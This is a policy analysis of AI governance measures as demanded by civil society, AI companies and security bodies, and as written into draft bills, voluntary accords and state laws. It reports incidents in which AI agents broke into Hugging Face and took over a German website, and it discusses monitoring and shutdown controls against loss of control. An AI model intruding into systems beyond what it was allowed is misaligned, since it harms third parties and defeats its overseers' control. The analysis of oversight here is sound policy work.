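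Mökander also notes that commercial auditors aim mainly to reassure, while activist researchers try to expose an injustice so that someone reacts. He warns that safety audits can become a box-ticking exercise that leaves everyone feeling safer than they are.

### Who should do the auditing

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, argue in detail that civil society should take part in audits. They classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. A first-party audit is done internally, a second-party audit is done by a contractor for the developer, and a third-party audit is done by someone who has no contract with the developer. Third parties can include regulators, academics, journalists, rights organisations and the people a system affects.

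This definition is stricter than the usual one in extreme-risk surveys. Hartmann and colleagues would call the audits in the 2023 survey second-party, even if experts conduct them, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. They worry about "audit washing", in which a contractor assesses a client leniently and the client then advertises the result.

Besides independence, part of the argument is that an audit can find only the harms that someone thought to look for, and affected people often know where to look. For example, a benefits system might wrongly flag people with two surnames because an old database stores only one. An engineer may never test for this, but a welfare adviser would hear about it every week. Hartmann and colleagues cite a real case of harm, in which Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud frequently labelled immigrants as fraudsters.

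They also argue that outside auditors need better access. Testing a system from the outside can reveal a difference in results, but finding the cause may require access to the training data or the model itself. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest online platforms, and Hartmann and colleagues want journalists and rights organisations to have it too. They criticise the AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no comparable right, and want one at least for high-risk systems, such as those that affect people's rights.

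Wide access to models for testing is riskier when the tests involve weapons. A journalist who tests a hiring tool can publish the method and results, but the transcript of a successful test on pathogens may itself be dangerous. For weapons tests, it makes more sense to give affected people a say in choosing the auditors and deciding what happens after a failure than to give them access to the model.

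### Demands that extreme-risk surveys rarely include

*AI Accountability Agenda*, from Senator Markey's office, describes a 63-year-old Army veteran and delivery driver who learned from an automated email in 2021 that he had lost his job. An algorithm had judged his performance, and when he appealed, he got more automated emails. He needed a person who could review and reverse the decision, and a pre-deployment assessment of the underlying model would have been little use to him. Markey's proposed No Robot Bosses Act would prohibit employers from relying primarily on automated systems for certain decisions about workers.

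Surveys of extreme-risk specialists seldom cover such measures because their questions are about what frontier AI companies should do. A ban on automated dismissals applies to employers, including many that use software far simpler than a frontier model. A right of appeal also applies after a harm, while most measures in the surveys are meant to prevent harm.

Labour issues are prominent in these demands. At a New York State Senate (2026) hearing on high-risk uses of AI, the chair put workers' representatives on the first panel. She opened with harms that had already surfaced, including the discrimination alleged in a class action against the software company Workday over its résumé screening.

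In a letter to Congress published by the Economic Policy Institute, unions, CDT, the research institute Data & Society and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for federal protection for workers. They want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, partly because a rigid framework would soon be out of date. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaign on catastrophic risks, signed as well. Support therefore runs in both directions between rights organisations and groups that campaign on catastrophic risks, although signing a letter takes much less effort than campaigning on its demands.

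Other demands concern corporate power. In April 2026 AI Now published a toolkit to help states and cities stop the expansion of AI data centres. Such limits could slow the training of frontier models if enough places adopted them, but a moratorium in one state may move construction to another.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, combines the two agendas in her opinion piece *Slippery slop*. She calls for mandatory testing of advanced AI systems and independent supervision, which many extreme-risk specialists would welcome. She also wants lawmakers to consider breaking up the largest AI companies, and wants officials to use existing laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection against them now. She believes executives can be personally liable.

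She objects to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies coordinate on slowing development. Some extreme-risk specialists see antitrust law as an obstacle to cooperation on safety, but to people who fear corporate power, an agreement between the dominant companies to limit what they build looks like a cartel, whatever its purpose. A government-run limit on development might satisfy both sides, because the companies would not have to negotiate it among themselves.

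Breaking up the companies could reduce the danger that a few people gain excessive power through AI, but it could also create more competitors with a reason to cut corners, so its effect on extreme risk is uncertain. Rights organisations can argue for limiting corporate power without resolving that uncertainty, but a funder focused on extreme risk would need to resolve it to make the case for a breakup.

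### The objection to extreme-risk framing

Some critics think talk of human extinction makes AI policy worse, partly because they find the evidence for it lacking. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares a conference on artificial general intelligence to a service of somebody else's religion, full of friendly people with an unshakable belief in imagined threats.

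The lack of a precedent for extinction is a reason to distrust precise probabilities, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. The line between present and imagined harm has become less clear. Khan cites the automated hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a series of similar breaches as reasons to hold executives accountable. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at AI Now, holds companies that neglect standard cybersecurity responsible for AI's rogue behaviour. He can demand better security without accepting any prediction about extinction.

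Another part of the complaint is that the framing benefits the industry. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry has imposed. If a technology seems so powerful that only its makers understand it, politicians may let the makers write the rules. Khan sees this in the proposals for self-regulation and compares them to Meta's earlier promises to govern itself.

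The suspicion is reasonable, but a claim can be convenient for a company and still be true. Former employees make it too. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, told the New York council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. His testimony is hard to dismiss as company marketing because he was arguing for more regulation of his old employer, though it doesn't establish the probability.

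The complaint most relevant to funders is that legislators have limited time, and a hearing about extinction may leave little of it for hiring software. AlgorithmWatch makes a similar complaint about the attention that extreme positions get. The order of speakers at New York's two hearings loosely illustrates the worry. The state Senate began with labour representatives in January 2026, but the city council began with former AI company staff in October. EPIC's link to its own testimony at the council hearing starts almost nine hours into the recording. Two hearings can't show that one concern takes time from the other, and the publicity around Coxon may have brought the council to the subject.

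### Can the same oversight serve both?

The usual reply is that a regulator or auditor with real powers can look for more than one kind of harm. The New York City bills are a good test of this. One would forbid companies to sell or deploy certain AI models in the city unless an outside body had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. According to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, the validation would cover performance, privacy, safety and disparate impact (greater harm to one group, even under a neutral rule).

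Other bills in the package would protect employees who report serious threats to public safety, require disclosure of certain safety incidents and let people sue companies that failed to guard against foreseeable misuse. The first two resemble measures that ranked highly in the surveys, and rights organisations usually want remedies like the right to sue. The council had not passed any of the bills at the time of the hearing.

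The validation bill also illustrates the difficulty of auditing for several harms at once. Testing for disparate impact requires data about different groups of people and knowledge of how a customer uses the system, while testing for help with weapons requires specialists in biology or cybersecurity, and perhaps secrecy. A validator with funding for only one team could complete all four assessments but do three of them badly. Shared powers to demand documents, enter a company and block a sale would save effort, but each harm would still need its own tests and staff. The penalty of up to $25,000 per instance could be trivial or severe for a large company, depending on what counts as an instance.

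Some organisations have already backed frontier measures for reasons other than extinction risk. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against abuses by large technology companies, supported New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to have enforceable safety plans. It signed a coalition letter comparing the moment to the early days of social media, when legislators failed to put basic protections in place. People who think extinction very unlikely can still find that comparison convincing.

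This suggests that extreme-risk campaigners gain more by asking for a specific power, such as the right to inspect a company's safety records, than by asking others to agree with their forecast. They would also have to accept that allies will use the power for other purposes. An inspector who finds no sign of dangerous capabilities might still fine the company for misusing personal data.

### What a mixed committee agreed on

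The Partnership on AI brings technology companies and civil society together. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* draws on a committee of 20 people, including staff of Google, Microsoft, Apple and IBM as well as the heads of CDT and Data & Society. Nobody on it represented OpenAI or Anthropic. The priorities were:

- security and privacy safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision
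- better documentation and public reporting
- international coordination
- protection of human voices and reliable information
- public understanding of AI and help for workers
- clearer goals for national control over AI

Under the first three, the committee supported several measures that also interest extreme-risk specialists. It wanted better tests and monitoring for agents, with oversight that depends on the stakes and on whether an agent's actions are reversible. It also wanted a public collection of validated tests, and it wanted governments to recognise one another's audit requirements and evaluations. A company could then avoid repeating the same audit in ten countries, and a regulator with few experts could rely on work done elsewhere, but a weak audit in one country would also count in the others.

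The committee was much more cautious about measures that would restrict companies. It asked for a deeper understanding of the need for legal frameworks on liability, whereas Khan wants officials to enforce existing law immediately. Its priorities don't include protecting whistleblowers, limiting the release of dangerous models or breaking up large companies. Because the committee includes Google and Microsoft, it was unlikely to propose break-ups. It also chose priorities for a single year of summits and negotiations, so leaving a measure out doesn't mean that every member opposed it.

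CDT's chief executive sat on this committee, and CDT also signed the letters defending state laws and asking for federal protection for workers. A funder who read only the committee's priorities would underestimate what CDT will demand from companies when those companies are not taking part.

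## What AI companies and national-security bodies ask for

According to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), by early 2025 the leading AI companies had stopped asking Washington for regulation and warning of dangers, and were instead explaining which policies would help them expand and beat China. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted Congress to pass binding safety rules, and the head of Anthropic wanted the whole industry to slow down.

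Anthropic's position changed less than OpenAI's. Around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the risks from cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained that the company had asked for little more than transparency until then because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take. A detailed law might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would give legislators the evidence to write narrower rules later.

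Amodei now thinks the evidence exists, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models can threaten banks and infrastructure. He wants the law to treat the largest models somewhat like aircraft. Outside testers would check each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

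### Legal duties and voluntary promises

OpenAI reached a similar position later and more abruptly. In May, Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) paraphrased Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, as saying in an interview that AI companies need light regulation and government contracts. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported state laws on safety reporting and whistleblowers. It also wanted Congress to require evaluations of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body.

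On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent, and to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model broke into its systems during testing.

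In the same statement, Lehane endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on standards for AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that the company had lobbied against some. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's endorsement came too late to help legislators pass them. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that the governor signed the bills on assessors and auditors that same day. OpenAI's behaviour during negotiations over a federal law will be a better test of its support.

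The table compares Anthropic and OpenAI in the second half of 2026. The entries come from their policy statements and a bill that Anthropic drafted.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of models | Legal duty | Legal duty, preferably federal |
| Incident reporting | Legal duty | Legal duty |
| Whistleblower protection | Legal duty | Legal duty, through state laws it supports |
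| Information security | Legal duty | Legal duty |
| Government power to stop a model | Yes, but only through a court in the draft bill | Shared government limits on when to slow or stop, with no specific power named |
| Outside evaluators embedded in the company | Voluntary, with proposals for legal requirements promised | Voluntary |
| Slowing the whole industry | Coordination between companies, with legal options under study | Coordination between companies and shared international standards |

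The other companies have committed to less. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, reports that Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis expressed support for slowing development. His support doesn't commit Google to a legal duty, or to the embedded evaluators that OpenAI accepted.

Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, has spent heavily on the other side. In October, a journalist reported that the company had put $65 million into politics for the 2026 midterm elections and then taken back $25 million. The blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), who quotes the journalist in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, describes this as money against regulation. The remaining $40 million is still a stronger sign of priority than a statement that costs nothing. Meta may have taken money back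 because it softened its position or because it thought the campaign was failing.

Other businesses also disagree with one another. Technology groups complain that differing state rules are too expensive to follow, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. But the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Its members may see themselves mainly as customers or possible victims of AI companies, which would give them different interests from those companies.

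### The calls to slow development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that safety work could no longer keep up with the growth in AI capabilities. His two main reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wanted slower progress rather than a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

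He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

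Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine the training process, check whether a company follows its own rules, and report incidents. They could find things that a normal audit would miss. For example, a company might promise to isolate its agents from the internet during training. An auditor who visits twice a year can read the policy and test the finished model, but an evaluator with daily access might notice that an engineer turned off the isolation to meet a deadline.

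But embedded evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to see its problems as its staff do. If the company also chooses and pays them, Hartmann and colleagues would probably not count them as third parties. Whether they are better than ordinary auditors will depend on who can dismiss them and whom they can report to.

The second step is legally harder because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they make. Amodei accepts that some of this coordination needs government support. Khan's objection to an antitrust exemption applies here, as does the concern raised at GovAI's 2023 workshop that antitrust law might prevent cooperation on safety.

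The companies also agree less than the headlines suggested. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about one of Amodei's main concerns, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.

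According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. The third step therefore started with little support from the US and Chinese governments, the two most important to it.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with principles for legislation and an account of Anthropic's voluntary steps. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presented five elements as a minimum for an effective law and opposed broad preemption, in which one federal law overrides many state laws. That was partly a response to criticism of the bill Anthropic had drafted.

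### What happened when Anthropic wrote a bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published the draft, which Anthropic had shared privately with a few congressional offices. The draft shows how much a familiar measure can change when someone has to define it.

Under the bill, large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, also describes the conditions for blocking a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's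 control. Only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

These limits are high. If an evaluator found that a model could help criminals shut down a chain of hospitals, with likely damage of $800 million and 40 serious injuries, Commerce could not use the bill to stop the model. The limits come from existing California law and help protect companies against arbitrary orders, but they leave out harms that most people would consider disasters.

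Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced that summer:

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Must meet standards or licensing requirements |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce must ask a court | Commerce can issue an emergency order |
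| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides many, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides many |

The row on emergency orders draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), which adds that an order could cover development and internal use as well as release.

How Anthropic's draft treats evaluators matters most for comparison with the expert surveys, which ranked third-party audits near the top. The draft would let companies pay evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but a lenient evaluator could still win more customers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap audits that cause companies the least trouble. The surveyed experts who supported audits probably didn't have audits like these in mind.

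Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a starting point for discussion. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody ever does. He promised clearer limits on preemption and proposals for evaluator requirements, and said the company was still considering how to prevent evaluator shopping. He also said Anthropic would explore ways for the government to adjust the whole industry's pace. So in October the company had not yet worked out how to put its best-known proposal into law.

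The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praises its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. A court could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, which thezvi considers a big improvement on earlier rules. Thezvi also complains that a case like the Hugging Face attack would fall below the damage threshold and trigger nothing. But Cimino says the draft requires a report whenever a model escapes containment and gains access to outside systems, which seems to cover that case.

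The disagreement over court approval is harder to resolve. Requiring a judge's approval gives a company some protection against an official who wants to punish it for political reasons, a danger thezvi takes seriously. But a dangerous model can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare their arguments. Thezvi would let the government take a model down first and argue about it in court soon afterwards. This seems better when the harm would be irreversible, provided the hearing really is quick.

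Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, after the draft leaked. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

### Why companies support rules for themselves

A company can sincerely believe in a measure and also profit from it. Outsiders can't see its motives, but some possible business reasons fit its proposals better than others.

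A measure is easier for a company to support if the company already follows it. Lehane describes how OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model and checks its alignment before wider use inside the company. He names monitoring as the most urgent subject for industry standards and wants the law to require it. OpenAI was also among the first companies to sign voluntary testing agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart, so compulsory federal testing would be less of a change for OpenAI than for a company without such an agreement. However, companies also learn which measures work by trying them, so the overlap between what they do and what they ask for doesn't prove self-interest. Nor does the overlap explain their support for embedded evaluators, whom both companies had yet to let in.

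Another possible reason is that a law also applies to a company's rivals. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, accepts that many safety concerns are genuine but notes that the big American companies are commercially vulnerable. According to a Mozilla report, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Critics close to the White House say the companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors.

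The proposals only partly support this. Anthropic's June framework applies to a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Lehane wants to exempt start-ups and says safety policy should not become a way of restricting open models. As written, the duties would fall mainly on OpenAI, Anthropic and their largest competitors.

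But an exemption may not remove all the costs. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the $500 million revenue limits in state laws spare them a heavier burden. Their claim is plausible, since Baker Botts expects safety testing and incident reporting to influence contracts between AI developers and their customers. A hospital that buys software from a ten-person company might demand the same documents that it gets from Anthropic. Nobody seems to have measured how much this costs, however, so the claim is unproven.

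Safety can also be a good reason to want laws that bind rivals. One worry from GovAI's 2023 workshop is that companies will give up profit for safety only if their competitors do too. A legal duty would help the company that is already careful, but it would also address this worry by making its competitors more careful.

The best-documented business reason is the wish to replace differing state rules. OpenAI's June agenda supports overriding state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists, and Anthropic's draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A single national rule would be cheaper to follow. Preemption may also be necessary to pass a federal law. Cimino says that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any bill that doesn't limit regulation. By September OpenAI had softened its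 position somewhat. Lehane encouraged states to keep legislating until Congress acts and said that harmonising the rules shouldn't freeze them.

Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after an unpredictable administration had targeted it. This would explain why the draft would bar every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model, and would require Commerce to go through a court. A simple wish for weak regulation explains the text less well, because the draft would also impose many new duties on Anthropic.

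Public hostility may matter too. Lehane told Axios that bad politics could crush the AI companies if they don't share the wealth they create. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer predictable rules to sudden bans. But investors also like rapid growth, so a share sale gives Anthropic a reason to avoid a slowdown as well as to look responsible.

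These motives help funders predict where company support will weaken. Companies will probably keep backing tests they already run and a single set of federal rules. Their support is less reliable for strict auditor standards or a power to stop a model quickly, because those measures take decisions away from them.

### What the security case adds

Intelligence services and defence ministries rarely publish positions on AI bills, so much of the public argument about AI and national security comes from government testing bodies, research institutes and legislators with security responsibilities. These groups' concerns overlap most clearly with those of extreme-risk specialists on theft, weapons and cyberattacks.

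Protecting model weights matters because many other measures stop working once someone steals the weights. A company can screen its customers, block dangerous requests and suspend accounts, but none of this affects a thief who runs a copy on their own computers. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove its refusals, and the company can't recall it. Amodei therefore wants legal security standards for weights, regular attempts to break into the company's systems, and cooperation with the government against major attackers. He also wants action against unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers to gain some of that model's abilities without stealing its weights.

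Security-minded legislators put at least as much effort into chips. Late in 2026, members of both parties were trying to add export controls to the annual defence bill. According to Lau and colleagues, one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced AI chips or giving it remote access to them. Amodei supports restrictions on chips, and Tom's Hardware says that OpenAI reportedly does too. The 2023 expert survey doesn't show how specialists rank export controls, because it covered what companies should do, and governments impose export controls.

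AI companies and national-security bodies also share an interest in testing. A government can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons that a company isn't allowed to hold, and it can warn power grid operators if a model learns to attack the grids. Senator Mark Warner, who may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify AI models. For now, federal policy relies mostly on voluntary measures, including a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

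One of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed would require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards. Screening could stop someone who got instructions for a biological weapon from a stolen or freely available model from ordering the genetic material. It is therefore a useful second barrier when controls on models fail, though it does nothing against cyberattacks.

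Reporting incidents to the government gives officials a chance to respond before an attack spreads. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require prompt reports of lost control over AI agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards. The House's new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out what caused an incident. It has no special power to demand answers from companies, so a legal duty to report would make its work much easier.

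Cibralic and colleagues at RAND suggest steps that companies could take without waiting for a law. Frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes could write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They could also set up formal ways for staff to escalate concerns. Large customers, investors and insurers could require these steps before doing business with a company. That might influence companies that ignore voluntary standards, but only if the insurer or customer can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

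### Secrecy and speed

Security bodies and rights organisations may both want a company to report what it finds, but they want the report to go to different people. Suppose a test shows that a model can break into the software that controls water pumps. If the company publishes the method at once, criminals can use it before the utilities repair their systems. If it tells only the government, the utilities can fix the problem first, but customers and researchers may never learn that the model was dangerous. An intelligence service might prefer to leave the flaw unrepaired and exploit it against another country.

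One compromise is to give officials the full details and publish a shorter account of the danger and the company's response. Lehane's proposal to tell organisations when a model has entered their systems would help some victims directly, but it would not guarantee that the public finds out. OpenAI's record shows why a legal duty to disclose matters. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Business Times, that company officials knew for weeks, without disclosing it, that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website.

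Secrecy also limits who can be an auditor. An assessor who tests whether a model can help with biological weapons may need a security clearance and a protected laboratory. Lehane prefers federal standards partly because they could govern assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Rights organisations want audits to include journalists and community groups, but such standards would probably keep most of them out of weapons tests.

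Pausing raises a different conflict, because people who see AI mainly as a contest between states will worry about who continues during the pause. If American companies were nine months ahead of China and stopped for six months while Chinese developers carried on, the lead would fall to three months. If China can steal the newest American model, there is hardly any lead to begin with. Amodei tries to address this by combining slower development with chip controls and stronger protection against theft. These measures depend on each other, so security officials would be much harder to persuade to accept a slowdown without the other two.

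Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described a limited period in which advanced AI can help defenders repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. A pause in development could waste some of that period if rivals kept going, but a delay in public release need not, because a company can still give trusted defenders early access. Extreme-risk specialists may therefore find security officials more willing to support restricted release than a halt to research, even though restricted release does little to prevent a company from losing control of a model internally.

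### What 350 foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, surveyed foreign-policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. The survey mainly asked who would be able to build frontier AI by 2035 and how well countries would be coordinating its governance by then.

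Over 80% of respondents expected governance to be more fragmented than coherent, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Respondents most often named an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement among many countries. This somewhat supports the third step in Amodei's plan, but it does not show how likely such an agreement is.

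These are forecasts, and the published results contain no ranking of measures. They don't show whether respondents favour audits, incident reporting or protection of model weights, or which of these they think would work. Someone who expects countries to adopt competing safety standards may still want a common one. The survey also can't show how respondents viewed the calls for a slowdown, because it closed about three months before Amodei made his.

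In a shorter article about the survey, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70% consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. The full results support only a weaker claim, that more than 70% thought an accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent. A respondent could believe this about an accident without thinking it the most likely cause of change.

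CFR invited its own members and a network of foreign-policy institutes, so the sample is not a panel of security officials either. Among the 232 people who gave their backgrounds, 28% worked mainly on international relations or security, but only 12%, or about 28 people, worked for a national government. About 84% were based in North America, and 39% rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI. The results are best read as the expectations of a well-informed, mostly American foreign-policy community.

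Their disagreement about who will build frontier AI is more useful for choosing measures. About 46% expected two or three actors to remain in control of the technology, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older. If the technology stays concentrated, testing duties and security rules for a handful of companies could address most of the danger. If it spreads, those rules would still give people more time to prepare, but screening of synthetic DNA and better defences against cyberattacks would have to provide more of the protection.

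## Which measures reached laws and signed commitments

A law or signed commitment is evidence of what a group of people could agree on at the time, but it doesn't show that its measures work. Most proposals never get that far. According to LawAI, state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150, or about one in eight, became law.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on the dispute over whether federal rules should override state ones. The most important American texts on frontier AI are therefore voluntary commitments and state laws.

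### The promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release with internal and external red teams, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks with governments and one another, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, and to prioritise research on bias and privacy.

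At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. However, each company could choose its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise and still accept a high level of risk. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, keeps a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

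The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is only a page long. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
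3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

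Companies may have agreed to more than these public texts contain. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier AI systems. The framework is confidential, so nobody can compare it with the expert rankings. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, asked the president to publish the framework.

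### The state laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which includes risk assessment, cybersecurity and internal governance, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They must also send the state's emergency office assessments of the risks from models they use internally. The law requires reports of critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers.

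New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole article with one focused on transparency and reporting.

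Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which adds annual audits. The first parts take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firms Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and Wilson Sonsini say most of the act takes effect on that date. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates incident reporting and whistleblower protection to 2028. All three sources say the audit requirement begins a year after the first parts.

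On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two more laws concerning the people who assess AI systems. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal to let state-approved private bodies certify models and to give participating developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors, with rules against conflicts of interest. Such laws could address the complaint from GovAI's 2023 workshop that audits had no agreed criteria, but a register does not by itself require anyone to hire an auditor.

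The state laws remain open to federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that the main federal attempts to override those laws over the following year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. The FRONTIER Act, still pending in the House, would be a statute. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency and incident reporting, which all three state laws cover, and in third-party audits, which only Illinois requires.

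### Ten measures in six texts

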